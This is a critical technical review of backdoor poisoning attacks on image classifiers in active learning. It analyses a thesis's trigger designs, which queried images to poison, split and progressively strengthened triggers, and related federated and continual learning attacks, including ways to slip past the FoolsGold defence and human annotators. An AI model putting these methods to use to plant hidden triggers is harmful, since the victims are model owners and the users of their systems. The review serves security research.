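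$$\min_\delta\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p$$

The second term keeps the pattern small. It is unclear from the formula whether each image gets its own pattern or all images share one. If they share one, this version of LIRA uses a fixed trigger.

Mendez's patterns are also much stronger than LIRA's. Doan and colleagues limit pixel changes to $\epsilon = 0.005$ and write that changes are typically invisible below 0.01. Mendez uses 0.1 and 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.2 allows changes of 51 brightness steps out of 255, about the same as the SIG bands in the ALA experiments. People could very likely see changes this large, so LIRA's results in human inspection tests don't apply to Mendez's version.

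### Choosing which queried images to poison

Mendez's first experiment uses three fixed patches: a 3×3 white square, a 6×6 white square and a 4×4 checkerboard. It compares three ways of choosing which images in the batch to poison. Certainty poisoning picks the images the model is most confident about, uncertainty poisoning picks those it is least confident about, and random poisoning ignores confidence. Certainty here is relative to the batch, which the least-confidence rule has already filled with the images the model is least sure about.

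The table shows results after 15 rounds with 5% of each 1,500-image batch poisoned. Each figure is an average over the three patches.

| Network and dataset | Success, certainty (%) | Success, random (%) | Success, uncertainty (%) | Clean accuracy drop, certainty (points) | Clean accuracy drop, random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 99.4 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CNN, GTSRB | 95.1 | 96.3 | 94.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
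| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 72.8 | 33.1 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 97.5 | 91.4 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 94.6 | 79.1 | 45.5 | 66.3 | 13.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.5 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 32.0 | 2.1 |
| Inception, MNIST | 90.4 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Inception, GTSRB | 54.6 | 65.4 | 72.1 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

Certainty poisoning had the highest success rate in six of the nine rows. The clearest exception is Inception on GTSRB, where certainty poisoning did worst and uncertainty poisoning did best. This order was the same for all three batch sizes at the 5% rate.

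Mendez suggests that the model learns and retains confidently classified images more easily, and presents the method as a new contribution. A few months earlier, *Active Poisoning* (2024) described a similar method outside active learning, in an attack on models that classify brain signals. The attacker poisons the recordings with the lowest entropy. The paper argues that relabelling examples far from the decision boundary distorts the boundary most, and that any trigger able to overturn a confident prediction can probably overturn an uncertain one. The results of Wu and colleagues on low-confidence hosts are consistent with these arguments.

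If relabelling confident examples distorts the boundary, it should also lower clean accuracy, and on ResNet it did. With one batch size on GTSRB, certainty poisoning reached 94.6% success but lowered clean accuracy by 66 points. At the 5% rate, it passed 80% success on ResNet in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and batch size, and it lowered clean accuracy by at least 11 points in all eight. A model's owner would almost certainly notice a 66-point drop, though Mendez describes the accuracy drops in this experiment as minimal and the attacks as stealthy.

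The size of that drop also casts doubt on the success rate. Fewer than 5% of the training images had false labels, and the same number of randomly chosen ones lowered clean accuracy by only 13 points. Perhaps training failed in some runs and the network assigned most images to the target class, with or without the trigger. That would produce high attack success and low clean accuracy without a working backdoor. Checking this would require knowing how often the network assigned clean images to the target class.

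Certainty poisoning looks better on Inception, where it raised attack success on CIFAR-10 by 27 points over random poisoning with no extra loss of accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the network. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* argues that earlier methods of choosing images to poison raise attack success but ignore how well the backdoor resists defences. Many of these methods count forgetting events, in which a network gets an example right and later gets it wrong. At least one keeps the poisoned examples that the network forgets most often, so it favours hard examples rather than the easy ones that certainty poisoning selects.

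### How many images the patches needed

Mendez reports in the abstract success above 95% on MNIST with 1% of the data poisoned, particularly with certainty poisoning and the CNN. Success did exceed 95% for the two larger batch sizes, but certainty poisoning contributed little. With batches of 1,500, certainty poisoning reached 96.59% and random poisoning reached 96.56%.

Mendez also writes that five poisoned images were enough for about 90% success on MNIST, but five is the number per round (1% of a 500-image batch). Over 15 rounds, the attacker poisoned 75 images, which is still a small share of a training set that grew to 8,700.

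Attack success rose fastest in the first five to ten rounds, and Mendez recommends concentrating defences in those rounds. With one of the triggers, success against the CNN on MNIST reached 100% by the fourth round and could rise no further. The attacker always started in the first round, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attack that began later, say in round 10, would work less well.

The CNN results contradict Mendez's conclusion that a patch's size matters more than its pattern. On GTSRB, at the 1% rate and with batches of 1,500, the 16-pixel checkerboard succeeded 99.0% of the time, the 36-pixel white square 81.8% and the 9-pixel square 71.6%. On CIFAR-10 at 5%, the checkerboard again did best, with 78.6% against 62.2% for the large square. This fits Yang and colleagues' results with alternating pixels. On ResNet, however, the large square usually did best.

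### Small patches against whole-image triggers

The fairest comparison between patches and whole-image triggers uses the CNN with random post-query poisoning and batches of 1,500. The patch figures are again averages over the three designs. WaNet uses $s = 0.5$ and $k = 4$, and LIRA uses $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Patches (%) | WaNet (%) | LIRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
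| MNIST, 5% | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB, 1% | 86.0 | 86.5 | 75.4 |
| GTSRB, 5% | 96.3 | 96.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 16.5 | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 72.8 | 98.2 | 97.3 |

The whole-image triggers had a large advantage only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, nearly everything worked. On GTSRB, WaNet matched the patches and LIRA did about 10 points worse.

On CIFAR-10, the wider coverage of warps and noise patterns probably outweighed any handicap from variation, which should make a trigger harder to learn, if anything. A warp or noise pattern can alter nearly all of a picture's 1,024 pixels, while the patches cover between 9 and 36. LIRA is also very strong in these tests.

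Separating these effects would require testing a fixed pattern that covers the whole image, such as SIG's stripes, in the same loop at a strength matched to the warp. It would also be useful to test a small patch whose contents vary between images, as in Random Backdoor. Mendez ran neither test, so the experiment can't show whether varying triggers work better or worse than fixed ones in active learning.

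WaNet's 89.3% is also far above its results in *SoK*, where it reached at most 59%, even at the highest poisoning rate. The missing noise mode and other differences between the two implementations may partly explain the gap.

### Poisoning before or after selection

In the fourth experiment, Mendez trained two copies of the CNN, one with pre-query poisoning and one with post-query poisoning. Both attacks chose images at random and used batches of 1,500 for 15 rounds. The table gives the attack success rates and, in brackets, the drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

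| Dataset and trigger | Pre-query, 1% | Post-query, 1% | Pre-query, 5% | Post-query, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 98.60 (1.3) | 99.98 (0.5) | 99.91 (1.3) | 100.0 (0.7) |
| MNIST, LIRA | 86.78 (1.6) | 99.72 (0.7) | 62.22 (2.6) | 99.96 (0.9) |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 62.81 (16.5) | 86.51 (10.0) | 89.61 (22.2) | 96.57 (9.2) |
| GTSRB, LIRA | 53.74 (20.8) | 75.43 (11.1) | 85.61 (32.0) | 87.15 (13.5) |
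| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 50.95 (2.7) | 89.30 (0.1) | 75.10 (8.4) | 98.22 (1.5) |
| CIFAR-10, LIRA | 81.47 (4.5) | 87.72 (−0.5) | 79.41 (5.9) | 97.29 (0.9) |

Post-query poisoning had the higher success rate in all 12 comparisons. At the 1% rate on CIFAR-10, the post-query attacker gets 225 poisoned images into training. Random selection would pick about as many of the 474 poisoned images in the pre-query pool, since a random sample of that pool would also be about 1% poisoned. But WaNet's success rate was 50.95% with pre-query poisoning and 89.30% with post-query poisoning, which suggests that the least confidence rule selected fewer than 225 warped images from the pool.

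Mendez also attributes the gap to selection but doesn't report how many poisoned images the model selected. The explanation is plausible because Zhi and colleagues found that adding a trigger can make an image less likely to be selected. *DLP* (2024), a defence that borrows from active learning to separate clean from poisoned training data, relies on the related idea that poisoned examples are the most predictable.

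That idea can't explain the early rounds, because the starting set is clean and the model hasn't yet learned the trigger. It also doesn't easily explain why success stopped near 51%. If the backdoor works on only half of the triggered images, the model should still be unsure about many of the rest, and the rule should select them.

The pre-query model lost more clean accuracy than the post-query model in all 12 comparisons, which is harder to explain by skipped images. If it had trained on fewer poisoned images, it would also have trained on fewer false labels and should have lost less accuracy. On GTSRB with LIRA at 5%, it lost 32.0 points, compared with 13.5 for the post-query model. Mendez describes the drops in this experiment as low, which is true for MNIST but not for GTSRB.

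Something other than the number of selected images must therefore differ between the two versions. The program may have poisoned the pool more than once. Mendez describes a pool that is already corrupted when selection begins, which implies a single poisoning, but does not state that the pool was poisoned only once. If the program had poisoned a fresh 1% of the remaining pool before every round, random selection would have put about 1,700 poisoned images into training instead of 225. That would explain the lost accuracy, but it would make the lower attack success even harder to explain.

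Mendez didn't include a run with random selection, which would have helped. If selection were random and the pool were poisoned once, the pre-query and post-query attacks should perform about equally well, and any remaining gap would have to come from another difference between the programs.

Some of the pre-query results also look unstable. LIRA's success rate on MNIST fell from 86.78% to 62.22% when the attacker poisoned five times as many images. The average would be about that low if two of the five runs failed almost completely and the other three reached 100%, but without the spread across seeds, we cannot tell whether this happened.

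Mendez presents pre-query poisoning as the more realistic threat, but in this experiment it still involves false labels. The attacker alters images of all classes, and the altered images enter training with the target label. The pre-query results therefore apply to an attacker who can both upload images and control how people label them.

### Whether LIRA or WaNet worked better

In the abstract, Mendez calls whole-image LIRA triggers the most effective. That ranking comes from the second experiment, which mainly concerns triggers that change from round to round. In the post-query results above, WaNet did better than LIRA in all six comparisons. The difference is trivial on MNIST and at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, but about 11 points on GTSRB at the 1% rate and 9 points at 5%. With pre-query poisoning, WaNet did better than LIRA on MNIST and GTSRB but worse on CIFAR-10.

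WaNet also led in most of the clean-label tests. Mendez treats this as a reversal caused by the correct labels, arguing that LIRA depends on overturning predictions during training and that a warp is more consistent across images. But WaNet had already led with false labels in the post-query tests, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. Neither trigger closely follows its original design, so the results are weak evidence about which original attack would do better in active learning.

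### Clean labels depend on which classes the model selects

The third experiment uses clean-label attacks, so the attacker can poison only queried images of the target class. Mendez measures success on test images from the other classes. The attacker can poison at most 2% or 5% of each 1,500-image batch, which is 30 or 75 images per round. The table gives success rates for the whole-image triggers, with $k = 8$ for WaNet and $\epsilon = 0.2$ for LIRA.

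| Network and dataset | WaNet, 2% | WaNet, 5% | LIRA, 2% | LIRA, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 90.7 | 95.1 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 30.8 | 60.5 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| Inception, MNIST | 50.8 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| CNN, GTSRB | 29.9 | 43.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 19.2 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inception, GTSRB | 49.2 | 51.8 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 80.6 | 91.4 |
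| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.5 | 91.0 | 55.6 | 88.7 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

CIFAR-10 was usually the hardest dataset to attack with patches and false labels, but it was the easiest here. Mendez attributes this to the number of target-class images in each batch. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so an average batch contains about 150 images of the target class, enough for either poisoning rate. GTSRB has 43 classes of unequal size. An average class would supply only about 35 images per batch, and a rarer one fewer. Thirty-five images are barely enough for the 2% rate and less than half the number needed for 5%.

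The counts that Mendez plots for each round support this explanation. The attacker often fell short of the maximum on GTSRB and MNIST but came closer on CIFAR-10.

MNIST's classes are nearly equal in size, so the shortage on that dataset must have another cause. The least confidence rule stops selecting a digit once the model classifies it reliably. With ResNet on MNIST, the number of poisoned images fell in the later rounds. A clean-label attacker therefore does best with a target class that stays difficult for the model. This limit doesn't apply to attacks with false labels, because any class can supply the host images.

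The CNN's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that using correct labels reduces the attack's success rate only slightly when enough target-class images are available. At the 5% rate, WaNet with correct labels succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the version with false labels and a coarser grid. The 92.5% success rate is much higher than Turner and colleagues achieved with unaltered images and a clean-label patch.

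However, Mendez doesn't report how often the triggers fool an unpoisoned model. A strong noise pattern fitted to a classifier may push images into the target class without a backdoor, as Narisada and colleagues' hidden trigger did. This is a particular concern for LIRA, whose success on Inception and MNIST fell from 100% to 75% when the attacker poisoned more images.

Inception's near-perfect results on CIFAR-10 need the same caution, because a network that assigned every image to the target class would also score 100%. The clean accuracy figures can't rule this out. In 12 of the 14 trigger settings (counting versions that split the trigger into pieces), Inception's listed accuracy drops on CIFAR-10 are identical to the CNN's. This is almost certainly a copying error, since two such different networks would not produce the same drops.

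Clean-label post-query poisoning fits an attacker who handles images after selection but before labelling. An outsider who uploads images has a harder task, because the images would be labelled correctly and might not be selected. Mendez didn't test these two constraints together. In the CIFAR-10 set-up, poisoning 1% of the pool with correct labels would take 474 images from a single class, or a tenth of that class's images in the pool. The number that reached training would depend on how long the model's predictions for that class stayed uncertain.

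## Experiments with triggers that change from round to round

An active learner retrains its model every round, which gives an attacker repeated chances to change the trigger. Mendez tested making the trigger stronger each round and planting a different piece of it each round. In the plotted results, neither was generally better than planting the whole trigger at full strength from the start, and a warping trigger that grew stronger did worst. Split triggers worked better than whole ones in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, but those attackers could submit altered models as well as poison their own data.

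### Raising the strength each round

In both designs, the model selects a batch of images, and the attacker then poisons a random 1% or 5% of the batch and gives those images the target label. Each run lasts 15 rounds, with batches of 1,000 or 1,500 images.

Mendez calls the first design progressive parameter adjustment. The trigger's strength in round $t$ of $T$ is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{\max} \cdot \frac{t}{T}$$

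where $\theta_{\max}$ is the final strength. For WaNet, $\theta$ is the warping strength $s$, and for LIRA it is the limit $\epsilon$ on pixel changes. With final values of 0.5 and 0.2, the strengths are:

| Round | WaNet, $s$ | LIRA, $\epsilon$ | LIRA limit in brightness steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 27 |
| 15 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 51 |

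Poisoned images from earlier rounds stay in the labelled set with their weaker triggers. If every round adds the same number of poisoned images, the average trigger strength after round 15 is 8/15 of the final strength, or 0.267 for the warp.

The trigger's strength at test time is unclear. Mendez writes that the test images carry the summed intensity of all the rounds so far, which, taken literally, would be 4 for WaNet, eight times the strongest warp in training. But the caption of an example picture describes taking the largest shift at each pixel, which would give 0.5.

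### Planting one piece per round

In the second design, sub-trigger division, each round's poisoned images carry one piece of the trigger, and the test images carry all the pieces used so far. Mendez cuts the warp or noise pattern into squares of 5×5 or 8×8 pixels. Fifteen non-overlapping squares cover 37% of a 32×32 image if they are 5×5 and 94% if they are 8×8.

Splitting the trigger gives the model few examples of each piece. At the 1% rate with batches of 1,500, the attacker poisons 225 images over the whole run. In an ordinary attack all 225 carry the same trigger, but here only 15 carry any given piece. However, a test image contains all 15 pieces, so the model can respond to their combined effect even if it has learned each one only weakly.

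### The plotted results

Mendez compares both designs with a "global trigger", the thesis's term for using the whole trigger at full strength in every round. The global triggers usually did best in the plots. On GTSRB with the Inception network, global WaNet and LIRA reached about 100% success within three rounds, while the split versions were at about 70% to 90% after 15.

Progressive WaNet was the weakest method. Its success rose more slowly than the other methods' on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed low or fluctuated with both the CNN and ResNet. Progressive LIRA did much better, especially on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The general ranking did not hold on GTSRB with ResNet, where global LIRA fell behind both progressive and split WaNet in the later rounds.

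Mendez suggests that the early warps are too faint for the model to learn, so the backdoor never becomes established. LIRA's noise is supposed to avoid this problem because it follows the model's gradients. But the starting strengths could explain much of the difference between the two triggers, whether or not the gradients matter. In round 1, LIRA's limit of 0.013 was already more than twice the 0.005 in Doan and colleagues' original design, while the warp was at a fifteenth of Nguyen and Tran's usual strength.

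The warp's faint start also doesn't fully explain why progressive WaNet failed to catch up. In the last five rounds, the warp was at least 73% of full strength, and at the 5% rate with the larger batches the attacker planted 375 images in those rounds alone. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, 225 images with a constant warp were enough for 89.3% success. The early images may have hurt the attack. Nguyen and Tran found that faintly warped images with false labels act like ordinary labelling mistakes, and in active learning those mistakes remain in the training set. If the test warp was the sum of all the earlier ones, it was also far outside the range of warps the model had trained on.

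In the discussion, Mendez describes both methods as good alternatives that differ little from global triggers. That may be fair for split triggers and progressive LIRA, but it doesn't match the plots for progressive WaNet.

### Identical rows in the tables

The thesis's result tables can't show how global and progressive triggers compare, because the rows for the two are identical. All 72 pairs of values match to two decimal places, across both triggers, three networks, three datasets, two poisoning rates and two batch sizes. Two different attacks would not produce this by chance, so one set of results almost certainly appears twice. The clean accuracy drops also match, except for four values for Inception on CIFAR-10.

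In a second duplication, the CNN and ResNet success rates for batches of 1,000 are the same as those for batches of 1,500, including all the rates for split triggers. Only the Inception results differ.

The tables also contradict the text. For GTSRB with Inception, Mendez reports that both global triggers reach about 100% success within three rounds, but the tables list final rates of 57% to 72% for WaNet and 78% to 88% for LIRA. The plots and their description are therefore the only direct evidence on how global and progressive triggers compare, and the plots have no error bars.

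The duplicated WaNet row probably belongs to the progressive trigger. For the CNN on CIFAR-10, it lists 50.7% success at the 1% rate and 58.2% at 5%. A constant warp with a coarser grid reached 89.3% and 98.2% in Mendez's pre-query and post-query comparison. A constant warp with the same grid reached 92.5% in the clean-label experiment at the 5% rate, even though correct labels should have made the attack harder. If this reading is right, gradually raising the trigger's strength lowered WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 by about 40 percentage points. There is no comparable evidence for LIRA.

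### How much splitting the trigger costs

The tables contain separate results for split triggers. The next table compares their success rates, in percent, with those of whole triggers from the later post-query experiment, using the CNN, false labels and 8×8 pieces. The strengths match, but the duplication makes it impossible to tell which batch size the split results came from.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | WaNet, whole | WaNet, split | LIRA, whole | LIRA, split |
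|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| GTSRB, 1% | 86.5 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| GTSRB, 5% | 96.6 | 97.0 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 89.3 | 84.4 | 87.7 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 98.2 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 97.2 |

Splitting the trigger lowered the attack's performance by at most about six points and sometimes seemed to improve it. The 5×5 pieces worked about as well as the 8×8 ones, although they covered much less of the image. The trigger therefore doesn't have to appear whole in any training image.

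Mendez also tested split triggers with correct labels. This comparison with whole triggers is more direct because both were tested with the same batch size, strength and poisoning limit. The table gives success rates, in percent, for 8×8 pieces at the 5% limit.

| Network and dataset | WaNet, whole | WaNet, split | LIRA, whole | LIRA, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MNIST | 95.1 | 65.3 | 78.6 | 59.7 |
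| ResNet, MNIST | 60.5 | 24.7 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Inception, MNIST | 91.0 | 46.2 | 75.0 | 49.9 |
| CNN, GTSRB | 43.7 | 15.8 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 27.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Inception, GTSRB | 51.8 | 3.8 | 59.3 | 3.2 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 99.1 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On MNIST and GTSRB, splitting the trigger usually lowered the attack success rate by 20 points or more. On CIFAR-10, it made little difference except with LIRA on ResNet, where the split version did better. The shortage of target-class images on MNIST and GTSRB probably explains the difference. Each round plants a different piece of a split trigger, so a round with few such images leaves one piece with almost no examples, and later rounds don't make up for it. A whole trigger is less affected because all rounds add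 examples of the same pattern.

### Split triggers in federated learning

In federated learning, the participants keep their data and take turns improving a shared model. In each round, a server sends the current model $G_t$ to $n$ participants. Participant $i$ trains it on local data to get $L_i$, sends back the change, and the server averages the changes:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L_i - G_t\big)$$

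Here $\eta$ controls how far the shared model moves. A malicious participant can train on poisoned images and can also alter the submitted model directly.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits a trigger among several malicious participants. In the image experiments, each of four attackers poisons local data with one piece of the trigger, and the test images carry all four pieces. The paper compares this with an ordinary attack that uses the whole trigger in training and alters about the same total number of pixels. Each round had ten participants.

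In the single-shot version, each attacker takes part once and multiplies its change to the model by $\gamma = 100$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, the server multiplies that change by $\eta/n = 0.01$, so the two factors cancel and the shared model moves almost exactly to the attacker's version. On MNIST, the four split-trigger attackers attacked in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the whole-trigger attacker in round 18. After 50 further rounds without poisoning, the split trigger still succeeded 89% of the time and the whole trigger 21%.

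That gap is large, but the comparison favours the split trigger. The attacks were matched on pixels but not on the number of submissions, and the split attack apparently replaced the shared model four times while the whole-trigger attack replaced it once. A fairer test would let the whole-trigger attacker submit in all four rounds.

Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who took part in every round and didn't scale up their changes. The split trigger did better here too, on three image datasets and a set of loan records. This setup is closer to data poisoning, but the attackers still controlled their own training settings. When the trigger was split into four pieces, they also made up four of the ten participants.

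In both versions, the complete trigger worked better than any single piece, even though no training image contained the complete trigger. In an MNIST example, none of the four pieces alone changed the model's prediction for an image of a 4, but together they made the model classify it as a 2. This supports the idea that a model can add up several weakly learned cues, which would also explain why Mendez's split triggers worked.

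The arrangement of the pieces mattered. Attacks did poorly when the pieces were in the four corners of the image, probably because convolutional networks combine information from nearby pixels first. Pieces that touched each other worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the model forgot them faster than pieces with a gap between them. On MNIST, pieces one pixel wide were too small. Forty rounds after the attack on MNIST, a trigger in the top-left corner still worked 91.57% of the time, compared with 1.45% for one in the centre, where the digit is. (The paper calls these two figures main accuracy, but the context makes it clear that they are attack success rates.)

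The results on the time between pieces are the most relevant to Mendez's one-piece-per-round design. When all four attackers submitted scaled changes in the same round, they damaged the shared model so badly that the attack failed. On MNIST and the loan data, the attack worked best at a particular interval between submissions, and with longer waits the model could forget the early pieces. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, intervals from 1 to 50 rounds gave similar results, so early pieces can survive many rounds of clean training.

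Splitting the trigger also helped the attackers get past FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to participants who keep submitting similar model changes. In round 30 on MNIST, the split trigger succeeded 91.55% of the time against this defence, compared with 2.91% for the whole trigger. This advantage does not transfer to active learning, because an active learner receives images and has no model changes from participants to compare.

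### Re-optimising the trigger as the model changes

A trigger fitted to one version of a model may work less well on the next. *A3FL* (2023) addresses this problem in federated learning, where earlier attackers either fixed the trigger in advance or optimised it against their local copy of the model. The server averages that copy with everyone else's, so the trigger is used on a different model from the one it was fitted to. According to *A3FL*, both kinds of trigger have low success rates when the attacker has a small budget, and those rates fall quickly once the attacker stops taking part.

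The proposed solution is to optimise the trigger against the changes that the shared model is likely to go through, including training that would remove the backdoor. This adaptive trigger changes as the shared model does. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with a per-sample trigger. Its generator makes a pattern for each image and keeps learning from round to round, so the trigger varies across both images and rounds.

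Attackers can also make a backdoor last by means other than changing the trigger. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also describes Chameleon, an attack that changes how the model represents poisoned images. It does this with contrastive learning, which trains a model to place some examples close together in its internal representation and others far apart. Another attack in the survey plants the backdoor late in training, when honest participants' changes have become too small to remove it.

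Late attacks like this one are a reason to doubt Mendez's advice to concentrate defences in the early rounds. In Xie and colleagues' every-round image experiments, the attackers also waited until the shared model had nearly finished learning.

### Backdoors that fade in continual learning

Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from birds and then deer from dogs. Learning a new task can overwrite what the model learned before, so designers either penalise changes to important weights or replay some old data.

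In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested whether this also overwrites backdoors. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and planted a backdoor during the first task. The table gives average success over the five tasks for a ResNet trained with a method that uses the old model's predictions to guide learning on new tasks.

| Attack | Trigger | Average success (%) |
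|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed | 75 |
| Dynamic attack based on c-BaN | Changes between images | 74 |
| Narcissus | Optimised, then fixed, with correct labels | 73 |
| Blind attack | Fixed, with altered training code | 92 |
| Latent attack | Fixed, with control of one task's training | 90 |

The first three attacks became less successful as the model learned new tasks. On one triggered picture of a dog, the fixed trigger stopped working at task 3, the changing one at task 4 and the clean-label one at task 2. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing attacks don't persist, but averages of 73% to 75% suggest that the backdoors faded substantially but not completely. The changing trigger lasted one task longer than the fixed one on that picture, which means little because its average was almost the same as that of BadNets.

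The two attacks that lasted were Guo and colleagues' own. In the blind attack, the victim unknowingly uses altered code that adds a penalty whenever the model fails to give a triggered image the target label:

$$\ell = L\big(\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda L\big(\theta(x^+), y^+\big)$$

The first term is the loss on a clean image $x$, the second is the loss on a triggered image $x^+$ with the target label $y^+$, and $\lambda$ is the second term's weight. The code also limits how much the loss on earlier tasks can grow.

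In the latent attack, the attacker controls training for one task and plants the backdoor in neurons that are likely to stay stable. The attacker picks the neurons on which the loss depends most strongly, because neurons important to a task changed little afterwards. In one test, 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, while 200 randomly chosen ones changed by 0.36. When Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor in random neurons, the attack began to fail at the second task.

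The paper also compared a fixed and a varying trigger within the latent attack. The fixed trigger was a 4×4 black patch on 5% of the first task's images, and the varying trigger was a 5×5 patch of random pixels at random positions on 15% of them. The fixed trigger's success rate was two percentage points higher with one learning method and five points higher with another. The paper presents the two as comparable, but the varying trigger had a larger patch and three times as many poisoned images. The result is consistent with the idea that varying triggers need more poisoned examples, but it is no evidence that variation makes a backdoor last longer.

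### What an attacker could use in active learning

Federated and active learning differ most in what the attacker can submit. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) measured how much this matters in a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants. Eight malicious participants who altered their models were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400. Results that rely on scaled model changes, such as the 89% in the single-shot attack, are therefore weak evidence of what someone could achieve by uploading images.

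Splitting a trigger needs only poisoned data, so it could carry over to active learning. Mendez's results show that it works when the attacker can poison selected images and falsify their labels. An outside attacker, however, can't control which pieces the acquisition function selects for training. Suppose the attacker uploads 15 images of each of 15 pieces and the model selects 45 of the 225. Those 45 images would all show the same pattern if the trigger were whole, but if it were split, they would include an average of only three examples per piece, and some pieces might be missing. The clean-label results on MNIST and GTSRB suggest that this would hurt the attack badly.

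Re-optimising the trigger each round is harder to carry over from federated learning to active learning, because a federated participant receives the current model from the server and someone who uploads images usually doesn't. Double-Cross's attacker queried the victim model instead, using up to 520,000 queries for one trigger. At that rate, training a new generator from scratch for each of 15 rounds could take up to 7.8 million queries. The attacker also can't update images that are already in the labelled set, so each new version of the trigger would start with no examples there unless it shared features with earlier versions.

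Attackers may also have less need to make a backdoor persistent in active learning. In federated and continual learning, a backdoor fades because the model keeps training without the poisoned data. An ordinary active learner keeps its labelled images and retrains on them, so the poison stays in the training set. Fading matters more when the learner discards images after use, as in Double-Cross, but repeated batches with the same trigger strengthened the backdoor in that case.

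Changing the trigger could still help get poisoned images selected. With Zhi and colleagues' fixed trigger, the model selected very few poisoned images after the first round. The model wouldn't have been trained on a new piece or pattern, so it might remain uncertain about images that carry it and keep selecting them. Mendez's per-round experiments can't test this, because the attacker poisoned images only after the model had selected them.

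## Tests with human annotators and inspectors

An active learner sends the images it selects to people for labeling, and they might notice a trigger. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested this for Double-Cross with paid annotators, who gave 98.1% of the triggered images the label the attacker wanted. However, these annotators only had to name the object in each picture. In other experiments, people who knew about the attack and looked for altered images caught more than 90% of those with patches, blended pictures or stripes and 61% of those with WaNet's warp. They couldn't tell images with LIRA's faint noise from the originals.

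### Double-Cross on Amazon SageMaker

In June 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues set up a ResNet50 network on SageMaker, Amazon's labelling service, as the victim of their attack. SageMaker sends images to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. An ethics board approved the study, and the attack could not affect other customers because the victim was the researchers' own model.

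They kept SageMaker's default margin threshold of 0.5, which is looser than the one in their simulations, so all the triggered images qualified for labelling.

Unlike an ordinary active learner, SageMaker also trains on the images that the rule does not select. The current model labels them for the next round of training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a trigger that makes the model confidently assign the target label, so that no person would see the image. They did not test this.

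The experiment used two sets of 500 images, one with grey-box triggers and one with black-box triggers on the same photographs. Each set had 100 images from each of five ImageNet classes. Three were target classes (recreational vehicle, Rottweiler and crayfish), each with 35 triggered and 65 clean images. The hummingbird and great grey owl images were all clean. In total, 210 of the 1,000 images carried a trigger.

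Workers saw one image at a time and chose one of the five class names or "unsure". The instructions followed SageMaker's guidelines, which do not mention malicious images, and the researchers deliberately added no warning. Three workers labelled each image, and all 3,000 labels came back in less than an hour.

The workers gave the desired label to 206 of the 210 triggered images (98.1%) and the correct label to 99.1% of the clean ones. They marked the other four triggered images, all crayfish, as "unsure". They were never unsure about a clean crayfish, so the trigger may have made some crayfish harder to recognise, but four images are weak evidence.

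The percentages for each class fit a single verdict per image rather than three separate answers. If so, combining the answers could have hidden one worker's doubt. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also did not measure the backdoor again after the labelling, because images with these triggers had already planted a backdoor in their simulations.

### Labelling and inspecting are different tasks

The SageMaker result is good evidence that ordinary annotators will give an attacker the labels a clean-label attack needs. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could see the trigger. The five classes are so easy to tell apart that a trigger would have to damage a picture badly before anyone confused a Rottweiler with an owl. A worker who noticed something odd could report it only by choosing "unsure", which most people would take to mean that they couldn't identify the animal or vehicle.

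Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues show a Double-Cross example that looks normal at ordinary size but has a visible trigger pattern when enlarged.

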